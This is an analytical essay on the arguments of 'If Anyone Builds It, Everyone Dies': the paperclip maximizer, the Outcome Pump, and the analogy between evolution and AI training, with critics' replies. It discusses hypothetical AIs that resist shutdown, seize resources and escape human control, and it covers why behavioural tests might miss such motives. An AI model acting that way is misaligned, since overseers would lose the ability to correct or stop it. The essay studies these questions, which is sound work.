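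The halt that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes could be justified even if the risk is much lower than the book claims. Bensinger argues that MacAskill's optimism depends on several debatable assumptions. He finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them are true, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. He compares this to seeing your relatives get on a flight that has a 10% risk of going down. You would call them back, he says, and even if they were fleeing a war and had no other flight, you would search desperately for a safer escape route.

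The plane comparison succeeds where the nest parable fails because it concerns what to do about a given risk, not how large the risk is. MacAskill replies that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He also denies that boarding and refusing to board are the only choices, since many smaller measures could make the journey safer. He worries that demanding a total halt drives away people who would support those measures. He once tried to persuade someone rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety to start donating. The potential donor thought that AI safety meant stopping AI, considered this impossible, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that this was largely because of an article by Yudkowsky in TIME magazine.

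Shlegeris told Bensinger that most practical decisions depend on weaker claims than the title's, but that critics could reasonably respond to the strong claim because the authors had chosen to emphasise it. Bensinger agreed that the criticism was legitimate. He wished reviewers would put more emphasis on how much they agreed with, since he cares far more about whether governments recognise the danger than about whether the risk is 20% to 50% or much worse.

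The writer Aella made a similar plea in another parable, which Mowshowitz reproduces. A man writes a book to warn the public about an asteroid heading for Earth. His fellow scientists don't dispute its path, but complain that the book isn't very good and ignores their objection that the asteroid is 20% slower. The parable fairly rebukes reviewers who accept the danger and quibble over details. It doesn't apply to MacAskill, because he disputes the path, or at least how confidently anyone can predict it.

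## The paperclip maximizer and the literal-minded wish

The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* resemble older stories in which a machine or a spirit ruins someone by doing what they asked. Writers have told such stories about computers since at least 1960. Critics have argued over these stories long enough to make them a good test of what an invented case can prove.

### Four stories and their morals

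In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener began with a real checkers program that reviewed past games, adjusted its own strategy, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He inferred that machines can go beyond what their makers understand and that, because they also work faster than people, we may notice a problem only when it is too late to switch them off.

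Wiener turned to fairy tales only after this. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and almost drowns before his master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener added a modern version in which a bottle factory is set to maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

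Wiener advises that when we can't step in once a machine has started, we should be sure that its purpose is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The tales illustrate this advice, but it would be just as sound without them. Wiener also presents them all as stories about literal-minded magic, but the genie that a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights* is malicious and has vowed to kill him. A malicious servant calls for different precautions than one that takes orders too literally.

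The philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips as an example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first time, he was warning against assuming that artificial minds would have human motives. He wrote that a superintelligence might have the sole goal of serving humanity, but that it also seemed perfectly possible for its only goal to be making as many paperclips as it could. Later in the paper, he imagined a well-meaning team making a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom still thought that building a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would minimize the overall risk, because it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

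*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is a later version of the wish story. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You own an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Further patches leave further loopholes, because what you want depends on how much you value her life, her health, her peace of mind and the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

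The pump works by changing odds. In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1. The rescue story is vague about how strongly the pump changes the odds, but the outcome depends on it. Suppose an ordinary rescue is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws your mother clear. If the pump never resets after the explosion and resets after 99% of rescues, a rescue is still 100 times as likely. If it resets after 99.9999% of rescues, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely. The disaster therefore requires both a badly chosen measure and very strong pressure to maximize it, and Yudkowsky chooses how strong the pressure is.

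Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide that an owl could help them build nests and watch for the cat. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning how to tame owls before bringing one home. The others reply that finding an owl egg is hard enough, so they will start there, and they fly off to look. The few who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl, but find it very difficult without one to practise on.

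The sparrow fable is about the order in which to do things, and it gives no evidence that AI resembles an owl. Readers know that owls eat sparrows, so they assume the danger before they have heard any argument for it. The fable also raises a problem for Scronkfinkle's side, since the sparrows may be unable to learn much about taming owls until they have one. Researchers today have AI systems to practise on, but these may be too unlike a superintelligence for the practice to be enough.

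### The paperclip case as an argument

Of the four stories, the paperclip maximizer comes closest to a complete argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system could be far better than people at finding means to an end, whatever the end is.
2. Such a system could have the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.
3. For almost any final goal, it helps to have more resources and to go on existing.
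4. People use resources that the system could use, and they might try to switch it off.
5. So a system of this kind would have a reason to act against people.

Premise 2 is an instance of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Premise 3 is the instrumental convergence thesis from the same paper. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as things that would help an agent achieve any of a wide range of final goals. Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

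Paperclips are a deliberately silly choice. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry, explains that the goal is a useful illustration because nobody is likely to implement it and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, it carries little emotional weight. The fact that no company would want a universe of paperclips is therefore not an objection to the parable.

The story supports premise 2 fairly well. It describes a machine with great intelligence and a worthless goal, and it is hard to find a contradiction in the description. That doesn't show that anybody could build such a machine, but a further argument doesn't depend on the story. Knowing what leads to what is useful for any goal. A chess program that searches for winning moves could search just as well for losing ones if its programmer reversed the score.

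Premise 3 answers a complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who puts the Sorcerer's Apprentice in a long list of technological scares, along with Frankenstein and the Y2K bug. He objects that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". That is a fair criticism of many films, but the paperclip maximizer has no wish to dominate anyone. It would come into conflict with people only because they use some of the steel and energy it needs to make paperclips.

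Still, a system with a reason to take resources might not take them. It might also care about obeying the law or stopping when told to, and those aims could outweigh the reason. Its goal might also be modest, although Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that even an AI that wants to make just one million paperclips might never stop, because it could always use more resources to check its count. This argument assumes that the AI wants to make success as probable as possible. If it were content with a 95% chance of having made a million, it could stop much sooner, though it might still choose a harmful way to get there.

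None of this gives a probability. Premise 2 is only that a certain combination is possible, and the passage where Bostrom introduced it equally allows for a superintelligence devoted to humanity. How often real training would produce either one is an empirical question. Premise 3 covers what a system would have reason to do if it had certain goals, but not how likely those goals are.

The paperclip case can still change someone's estimate of the risk by removing a false reassurance. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that any superintelligence would automatically be benevolent, and a 10% risk that building one would cause a catastrophe if not. Her overall estimate is then 5%. If the case persuades her that intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence, her estimate rises to 10%. It gives her no reason to go above 10%, because that figure came from her other beliefs about developers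 and their methods. A man who never believed in automatic benevolence has no reason to change his estimate.

### Would an intelligent system be so stupid?

Pinker's best-known objection, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), is that these scenarios are self-refuting. He argues that they require an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but dim enough to cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. They also require people clever enough to build it but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Pinker considers working out what a speaker means and balancing one aim against another to be part of intelligence.

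The usual reply is that a superintelligence could know what its programmers wanted and still not care, a point Bensinger used as the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. If its goal were paperclips, understanding that its programmers wanted something else would give it no reason to stop. Adding an instruction to do what the programmers meant would not help unless they could also make the system want to follow that instruction in the sense they intended. Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out the real intention behind their requests, which would be very useful if the system already wanted to help.

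This reply works for the version of the paperclip story in which the programmers make a mistake in the goal itself, but not for the version in which someone asks a helpful AI for paperclips and it takes the request too literally. Popular retellings often use the second version, and Pinker is right about those, because an AI that wanted to satisfy the request and could tell what the person meant would make a sensible number of paperclips. He also has a point about testing. In the story, the mistake gets past the programmers without explanation, so anyone who thinks this would really happen needs an argument for why tests would miss it.

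Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They think the standard argument uses two notions of intelligence. Its defenders support the claim that AI could escape human control by appealing to general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about what is worth doing. They support orthogonality by appealing to instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between premises, and Müller and Cannon hold that at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

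A defender can answer by using the instrumental notion throughout. An ability to find means may be very broad, covering engineering, finance and persuasion, and that breadth would make a system dangerous. The system could also think about ethics, and predict accurately what a good person would do, without being moved by it. Plenty of people seem to know what they ought to do and not care, which counts against some philosophers' view that anyone who truly grasps a moral truth must be motivated by it to some degree. If those philosophers are right, the orthogonality thesis needs restricting.

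Bostrom also gave a reason why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. If your top goal is X, and becoming someone who wants Y would make X less likely, then by your present standards the change is a bad idea. He applied this to a friendly superintelligence, which could be relied on to stay friendly, but it applies equally to one that wants paperclips. He limited it to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and thought that humans, with their many competing drives, might not have one. Developers today don't write a top goal into their systems, and nobody knows whether training will produce one. The reply to Müller and Cannon therefore makes the argument valid, but the argument still depends on a substantial assumption about what kind of mind the AI has. The story isn't evidence for that assumption, because Bostrom built it into the description of the machine.

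### What was the wish about?

The Outcome Pump has caused a different dispute, over what Yudkowsky was claiming with it. Large language models (AI systems trained to predict text and then to follow instructions) usually do what their users mean, and some people took this as evidence that he had been wrong in 2007.

The best-known form of the argument is more careful. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, an AI giving people a usable statement of them, and an AI caring about them. He agrees that MIRI's researchers never doubted that an AI would understand human values, and always expected it to be hard to make one care about them. But he argues that they also expected it to be hard to specify values, meaning to produce a function that people can consult to find out whether an outcome is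 good. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended. Barnett thought it was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary human, and that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

Barnett used the wish parable as evidence of the standard MIRI had in mind. Yudkowsky had written about describing "all the judgments you would make", which suggests an ordinary person's judgement rather than a perfected morality. Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the Disney version of Wiener's enchanted broom story, with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. Soares called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

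Yudkowsky answered that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that because wishes are complicated, developers have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, and that getting it into the AI's predictions doesn't achieve this. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Barnett replied that he had not said what Yudkowsky was denying, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be answering a stock character.

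A commenter then offered a summary that Barnett accepted. If human values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to come to care about them by chance. But now that GPT exists, the message that has to go into the AI might be very short, something like "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another commenter objected that the instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, could be part of the system, have access to the same information, and keep up with it.

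One commenter moved the discussion away from what anybody had said in 2007 by arguing that as an AI's model of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to specify in terms of that model, including the goals nobody wants. On this view, the important question is whether the intended goal becomes simpler relative to the others that would do equally well in training. If the commenter is right, both sides had been considering the wrong quantity. GPT-4's good answers show that human values have become easier to specify, but they don't show that training will favour those values over the alternatives.

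In 2024 Yudkowsky explained more fully that the parable was about how much information a system's preferences must contain, not how difficult it is to put the information there. He put the amount at somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits, using 13,333 as a stand-in. He wrote that the parable does not rule out that supplying the information could be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. In May he added a note above the original essay pointing out that its example is not an AI.

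Two people replied that he had missed part of the evidence, because language models both understand instructions and carry them out. One admitted that they don't always carry them out, and mentioned a harmless example from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in which a model asked for a poem without rhymes produces one that rhymes, though it may well be able to tell rhymed verse from unrhymed. The other suggested that Yudkowsky might have meant his warning only for systems far more capable than GPT-4, and asked him when the trouble should begin. For instance, would it count against his theory if a model as able as a top human on months-long computer tasks followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down?

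The essay's text supports Yudkowsky on the narrow question. The pump has no beliefs and can't read English, so the mother's death can't be the result of a machine misunderstanding a sentence. But his account also makes the parable much weaker than its reputation suggests. If the parable leaves open whether putting the information in is hard or easy, it can't by itself show that alignment is hard. Anyone who cites it, as a warning or as a failed prediction, needs premises from elsewhere. Barnett's evidence bears on one of those premises, that a usable description of what people want would be hard to get.

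Even the narrow claim is open to doubt. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety may depend mostly on an AI's willingness to reject options for rogue behaviour, and much less on whether it shares people's long-term aims. A pump that switched itself off unless it could use one of a few approved methods would often leave your mother in the building, but it would not blow her up, and it would need far less than an entire human morality. The argument leaves some standard worries about this approach unanswered, but it shows that Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on wanting the pump to grant the wish as well as do no harm.

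Yudkowsky's critics didn't invent the broader reading. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 online retelling by someone who liked the story, said that it is more accurate to imagine an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump than as a super-butler. It also warned that a mind which had not evolved with us "wouldn't know what not to do", which is very close to the claim Yudkowsky later denied making. A reader who reviewed Barnett's post found the 2024 note implausible and insisted on reading the essay as a parable about AI and genies.

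Like MacAskill, Barnett had to correct readers who misunderstood his plain prose, and he did so a year later by restating his claim in a few paragraphs. When Yudkowsky restated his own claim, he also had to specify which features of the pump carry over to AI, because he had not done so in the 2007 essay. A reader could reasonably think that the pump's ignorance mattered, or its power, or only how many things it would need to be told.

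The paperclip story has been reinterpreted in a similar way. LessWrong's reference entry now calls it a "squiggle maximizer" and reports that many people took it to be about an AI told to make paperclips. According to the entry, Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson was about developers who train an AI for one goal and get another that looks completely arbitrary. That lesson matches what MIRI now emphasises, though it fits poorly with Bostrom's 2003 version, in which the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal. Soares, in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, writes that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. If he is right, a company that tried to build a paperclip maximizer would probably fail.

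## Natural selection as a model of AI training

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training tends to miss its target, so a company that set out to build a paperclip maximizer would probably get something else. Their best-known reason is a comparison between AI training and human evolution. Unlike the aliens' nests and the Outcome Pump, human evolution really happened, so it could be evidence as well as an illustration.

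### From sweetness to sucralose

The analogy has five steps:

1. Over many generations, natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly and through relatives.
2. The people who resulted did not come to want fitness itself. They came to want things that had gone along with it among their ancestors, such as sweet food and sex.
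3. When people later gained new options, they used them to satisfy those wants without any gain in fitness. They invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and birth control.
4. AI training resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever scores well without settling the motives behind the score.
5. So a trained AI may want things that its training never aimed at, and may pursue them in new ways once it has options that it lacked in training.

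In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which *IABIED Book Review* retells, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that because evolution selects only for fitness, humans will eat only nourishing food and have sex only to have children. The other, who turns out to be right, expects humans to acquire many drives that merely correlate with fitness, such as a liking for tasty food and affection for their families, and to keep valuing those things even after they learn what fitness is.

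AI researchers call the corresponding failure inner misalignment. *IABIED Book Review* explains that the outer objective is the score programmers train on, and the inner objective is the goal the trained system ends up pursuing. The two can differ because several goals may produce identical behaviour during training, as with the barn-painting AI. Training may also favour simple goals over complicated ones. For example, an aversion to hunger and pain is much simpler to build into an animal than a concern for its genes.

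The biological half of the idea comes from evolutionary psychology. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky described human taste buds as adapted to a world where people were often near starvation and ate foods such as apples and roast rabbit. People still have those taste buds in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising. They act on the drives they inherited, without working out which behaviour would have maximized their ancestors' fitness.

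Soares relied more heavily on the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), making it his central analogy. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training and can reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees can't. He expects their alignment to break down at that point. Similarly, human intelligence turned out to work for building rockets as well as for hunting, while human behaviour became less tied to fitness.

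*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir gives the usual reason for arguing from human evolution, which is that it is our only example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. Simplicia had hoped for evidence about AI, and complains that she has been hearing the same analogy to an unrelated field for fifteen years.

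### MacAskill's disanalogies

MacAskill accepts the analogy as an illustration but not as a measure of how hard alignment is. He thinks AI training differs from evolution in ways that all favour the developers.

He considers one difference the most basic. Nothing in natural selection aimed at producing beings who would go on maximizing fitness off-distribution, whereas developers will be aiming at good behaviour there. He then lists four advantages that developers have:

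- They can watch an AI in a very wide range of environments, including ones they have chosen to provoke bad behaviour.
- They can shape an individual mind in fine detail throughout its training. Selection could only sort among minds that randomly varied genomes had built.
- They can use interpretability tools, which let researchers see, in a limited way, what is happening inside a model.
- They can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection rewarded intensely.

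These disanalogies are relevant by Bartha's standard because each one bears on the connection between the process and the motives it produces. A breeder in natural selection's place might have wanted people to keep maximizing fitness whatever they later invented. She could have offered early humans a sweet powder with no calories, watched them eat it, and adjusted the next round of selection long before anyone made sucralose. But she would have had to think of the powder first, and a developer who tests an AI faces the same limit, since the options that matter most may be ones that only a more capable AI would find.

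MacAskill also objects to inferring an AI's goals from what most possible goals are like. He argues that most directions in which a person can fire a gun miss the target, but we can conclude little from this about whether someone who is aiming will hit it. Harms, the MIRI researcher who answered Collier, agrees that the huge number of possible goals proves little by itself. He thinks the argument also needs the claim that developers aim poorly. The evolution analogy is supposed to support that claim, so MacAskill's list, which is entirely about how well developers can aim, addresses the right claim.

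### Gillen's reconstruction

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misdescribed the argument. In MacAskill's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares reason that sucralose would have been unpredictable from evolution's perspective and is misaligned with fitness, and that a superintelligence's goals will be similarly unpredictable and misaligned. Gillen thinks their chapter 4 reaches its conclusion in stages, which he reorders for clarity:

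1. Evolution and a series of AI examples show that training environments and the resulting preferences are linked in complicated ways that nobody understands well.
2. So alignment is not trivial, and fools shouldn't attempt it.
3. Some of the complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to patch.
4. So alignment has at least an intermediate level of difficulty, which depends on how hard the worst complications are to find and fix.
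5. Some complications appear only late, for instance after an AI has deliberated and learned a great deal.
6. So it is unrealistically difficult to remove them all with anything like present understanding.

On this reading, evolution supports only the claim in step 1. Gillen says the chapter argues briefly, with examples, that complications are hard to spot, but gives no support for the claim that they are hard to patch. He supplied the intermediate conclusion in step 4 himself.

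He then argues that MacAskill's disanalogies don't address step 1, because they concern the whole process of building an AI, while the analogy concerns a single training run. They could instead answer step 3, since wide testing and interpretability might detect complications, and fine shaping and training against power-seeking might patch them. Gillen replies that the strange behaviour of existing language models shows that present techniques don't detect or patch complications well. He also says that MacAskill ignores the late-appearing complications, which the strong conclusion depends on.

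Gillen and MacAskill agree about the analogy more than the tone of the dispute suggests. If evolution supports only the claim that training and preferences are linked in complicated ways, then, as MacAskill said, it does not measure how difficult alignment is. They still disagree about hidden and late problems, and Gillen is right that a reply needs to address those separately.

The evolution analogy may support a slightly stronger conclusion than Gillen draws from it. An observer who saw only the behaviour of early humans could have watched for thousands of generations without learning that humans would one day eat sucralose. This is a real case of a complication that behaviour does not reveal until new options arrive. However, early humans already liked sweetness, so an observer who could read their motives would not have needed to wait. The case shows that behavioural tests can miss a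 problem, which makes the quality of interpretability tools more important.

In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia makes a similar point. She thinks aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than the frequency of their genes. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have. He adds that they could also predict what today's language models will care about, which he says would be things we have no words for. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, one alien gets the general pattern right. The outcome may therefore have been predictable to someone who understood the process well enough, which leaves open whether AI developers understand training that well.

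A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the first to reply to Gillen, asking which of MacAskill's points could not apply to a single training process. Gillen explained that he meant only the automatic adjustment of parameters on a training set, without people examining results along the way and intervening. Fine shaping and interpretability both involve people intervening. The critic answered that very few readers would confidently read the book that way. If Yudkowsky and Soares did mean something that narrow, the critic said, they needed to explain what happens in practice, when developers do examine intermediate results and make changes. The critic couldn't remember them doing so.

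Gillen couldn't remember it either, but thought it mattered little for a general audience. Readers who accept that strange goals are hard to understand from behaviour, and that fixes often don't carry over to new situations, can easily work out the rest. This seems true, but MacAskill's list puts those very claims in doubt, so the argument doesn't help readers who don't already accept them.

The critic also called Gillen's complaint an isolated demand for rigour, since the book itself isn't precise about single runs and whole development processes. Another reader defended MacAskill's way of summarizing, saying that neither side is offering proofs and that if MacAskill thinks a supporting argument fails, he can fairly describe the case as resting on what remains. Gillen agreed about proofs, and changed his post after this reader called its title unreasonably aggressive. He said MacAskill's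 review had convinced him at first, and that he had spent the day writing out its strongest version before deciding that the original argument survived. The distinction he draws is in the chapter, but Gillen, a specialist sympathetic to the book, needed a day to set it out clearly.

### Whether developers will use their advantages

Harms accepts MacAskill's most basic disanalogy and thinks developers could, with care, train a system to be somewhat robust in unfamiliar situations. He doubts that they will. In his view, any plan to build human-level AI should at minimum involve three things:

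- The developers choose a clear and fairly simple goal that would not cause a catastrophe even if the AI pursued it with much more power than they expected.
- They train the AI on that goal, rather than on stand-ins for it, in a wide variety of environments, some of them adversarial.
- They test it in new environments that they had reason to think would be difficult, and start again from scratch if it fails.

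He predicts that the company that builds the first such AI will not focus heavily on this kind of robustness, and suggests a bet on it.

Harms's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that companies will use better methods just because they exist. But it makes evolution largely irrelevant, because natural selection is no evidence about how carefully AI companies work. The relevant evidence is what the companies test and what they do when a test goes badly.

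MacAskill is optimistic about alignment without having much faith in human competence. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he writes that he expects humanity to mess up the future even if alignment goes fine. Shlegeris, in an exchange with Bensinger reproduced there, says that MacAskill is more optimistic than MIRI about what happens if companies are *not* very thoughtful. So Harms and MacAskill disagree mainly about how much care alignment needs. Evolution can't settle this, because it involved no care. It missed its "target" without foresight or inspection, which is compatible with a little care being enough and also with a great deal being too little.

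### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks a better analogy is animal breeding, in which somebody chooses the traits. He writes that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction, including being switched off) would quite likely keep both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the currently friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might plausibly fail only at a level very far beyond present human abilities. He offers this as a tentative conclusion.

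Breeding, like AI training, has an intelligent overseer with an aim, which MacAskill thinks natural selection lacks. Simplicia points to breeding's successes, such as loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir answers with experiments that failed. Insects selected for small subpopulations evolved to eat larvae rather than to breed less, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less.

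The breeder wanted productive hens but selected for hens that outperformed their neighbours, and bullying was an easy way to do that. Simplicia thinks such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought hard enough about what they are selecting for. She sees them as reasons for care rather than proof that selection can't be steered. The bullying was also visible, so a breeder could notice it and change the selection rule.

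A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, answered Christiano's analogy with an example of a trait the selector cannot see. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey distinguish orange from green poorly. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see and put no pressure on how they look to people. Similarly, AI training might produce the intended behaviour on everything developers measure and very odd behaviour on what they don't. The staff member added that breeders start with the known core traits of a dog or a human and can change them only so much, whereas an AI has no such familiar core.

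A critic of this answer pointed out that AI training has advantages over breeding too. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but language models learned to write it from enormous numbers of examples. The critic also objected to describing training as a test that countless strange minds could pass. A neural network could fit its training data in a vast number of ways, but training is biased towards simple ones, so the pessimist has to explain why the simplest mind that fits the data would be a bad one. The MIRI staff member agreed that the bias exists but thought it too weak to remove the problem, and said the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims to know how to choose the training data.

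The critic has the stronger argument about the metaphor. A tiger's coat shows that selection leaves unmeasured traits free to vary, but not that the variation will be dangerous. The critic still thinks alignment is hard, but suggests the difficulty is better explained by our not knowing which data would produce the behaviour we want.

Another reply to Christiano is stronger because it concerns what happens after training. Human preferences took shape when people had few options and could barely change their surroundings. Technology then gave them far more options, including better ways to satisfy the same preferences. A commenter on Gillen's post argues that an AI will go through a similar change, from being a helpful assistant to being able to take over, and that the breeding analogy leaves this out because farm animals never acquire the farmer's powers. The commenter also thinks this change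 is impossible to test for. A developer could increase an AI's power gradually, but Bensinger's story about the general and his soldiers raises a problem for that approach. A developer could also try to fool the AI into thinking it could seize power, which the commenter compares to testing how a man would behave as emperor of the galaxy by making him an offer he would never believe.

The commenter has identified a feature of evolution that breeding lacks. The commenter concludes that an AI is essentially guaranteed to find better ways of satisfying its preferences outside human control, but that depends on what the preferences are. If one of them is to remain under human control, escaping would not satisfy it. In Christiano's case, the friendly breeders also continue their work as abilities grow, so there need be no single moment when an untested creature receives unlimited options. His analogy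 fits a gradual rise in capabilities under supervision, while the evolution analogy fits a sudden, unsupervised jump.

### What each death erases

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) uses the mechanics of learning to criticize the analogy as an argument about AI capabilities. According to that argument, evolution, a slow outer process, built human brains, a much faster inner one, and human abilities then quickly went far beyond anything evolution had built in directly. Soares and others expect AI training to produce a similar inner process that improves much faster than training itself can.

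Pope replies that the jump in human abilities had causes specific to evolution. A brain learns throughout life, but almost everything it learns is lost when its owner dies, and only the genome carries information to the next generation. If a generation lasts 25 years, a brain has nearly 800 million seconds to learn for each step that selection takes. That learning could do little for later generations until people became good at passing on knowledge through language and culture. Once they did, abilities could rise very quickly in evolutionary terms.

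AI training has no such bottleneck. Each adjustment changes the parameters that hold what the system has already learned, and the next adjustment starts from there. Training therefore doesn't keep discarding a large amount of learning that it could suddenly begin to keep. Pope's point is a strong objection to inferring a sudden jump in AI from the sudden jump in humans, but it doesn't rule out a jump in AI capabilities for other reasons.

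The same difference weakens the analogy's account of motives. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that a training run produces an actual AI, while evolution produces something more like a plan for building an organism, which then has to grow up and learn. To make people care about genetic fitness, a genome would have had to ensure that a child grew into an adult who reliably held a very abstract goal, whatever the child's environment. The essay says this was plainly impossible. If so, evolution's failure to do it is very weak evidence that developers, who adjust the "brain" itself, will fail too. It would be better evidence about developers who could choose only a network's general design and a few settings, but nobody is trying to align an AI that way.

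Defenders of the analogy consider this a minor objection, since selecting for one thing still produced creatures that want another. According to a comment on *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, the analogy was originally meant only to make that point, which is obviously true but which people don't always accept without an example. Another defender, much like Bensinger, uses evolution only to notice features of training that might produce unwanted goals. Pope's criticism hardly affects this modest use, but it seriously weakens the inference that AIs will be misaligned because humans are.

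A good test of the analogy is whether it correctly predicts other features of training. One participant in that discussion complained that natural selection had never helped them predict how a training algorithm would behave, and that it can't even distinguish between Adam and AdamW, two common methods of adjusting parameters. Another answered that thinking of training as natural selection gets a large number of things right, though not that difference. If the analogy is uninformative about the rest of training, there is little reason to trust it about catastrophe. A good record elsewhere would justify more trust, but only if the predictions were made before the results were known.

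Several people prefer to compare AI training with learning in a single human lifetime. Inborn circuits make sugar pleasant and burns painful, and they shape the values of a brain that starts with very little knowledge. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* thinks this resembles language model training much more closely than evolution does, though less closely than experiments on actual models do, and that it leads to different conclusions. People do become attached to pleasures that their reward circuits favour. But they also come to care about friends and causes, and many would refuse a drug that stimulated those circuits more strongly than anything else could. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also replaces evolution with an analogy it presents as better, and finds in it reasons for both reassurance and concern. Its conclusions are mostly pessimistic, so rejecting the evolution analogy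 doesn't commit anyone to optimism.

### Have people abandoned fitness?

The analogy also assumes that humans are badly misaligned with the process that made them, which some critics deny. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that many versions of the analogy misunderstand what selection favours. Biologists use "gene" both for a unit of heredity and for a stretch of DNA, and natural selection concerns the first. An organism that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would not be fitter, and human red blood cells lose their DNA. Fitness depends on having descendants who inherit one's traits. Most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, so by this standard they are partly aligned.

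The essay adds that people's interests besides reproduction led to industrial civilization and an enormous rise in population. It suggests that there might have been fewer humans if their drive to reproduce had been stronger. A commenter found this claim impossible to assess, since nobody can define or measure the alternative history. The commenter said we can measure how many babies people have now, which is far more than chance would produce but far below the maximum.

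The gap between how much people reproduce and the most they could is hard to explain away. A man who wanted only to spread his genes would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but very few men do. One defender of Soares adds that people who maximized fitness would rush to use any medical technology that let them have hundreds of thousands of children. The gap is probably older than modern contraception. Some modern hunter-gatherer societies commonly practise infanticide, though this may sometimes increase fitness by helping parents raise the children they already have.

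In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims. The modest one is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. The stronger one is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that ours include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He expects the first to be uncontroversial and sees more room for argument about the second. *Deprecated* tried to show that some humans do maximize fitness, though badly and through rough proxies. Its author later withdrew the essay and admitted to being entirely confused about what a maximizer is.

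*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* goes further than calling people partly aligned. It argues that selection acts on particular traits, which vary with conditions, and that fitness only measures the strength of that selection. We should therefore expect people to pursue the things selection favoured at various times, such as food and mates, and they do. A developer who trains an AI to classify pictures keeps the same standard throughout, so if the analogy holds at all, the AI should be even more likely to do what it was selected to do. Evolution therefore suggests robust rather than fragile alignment, as the essay's alternative title puts it.

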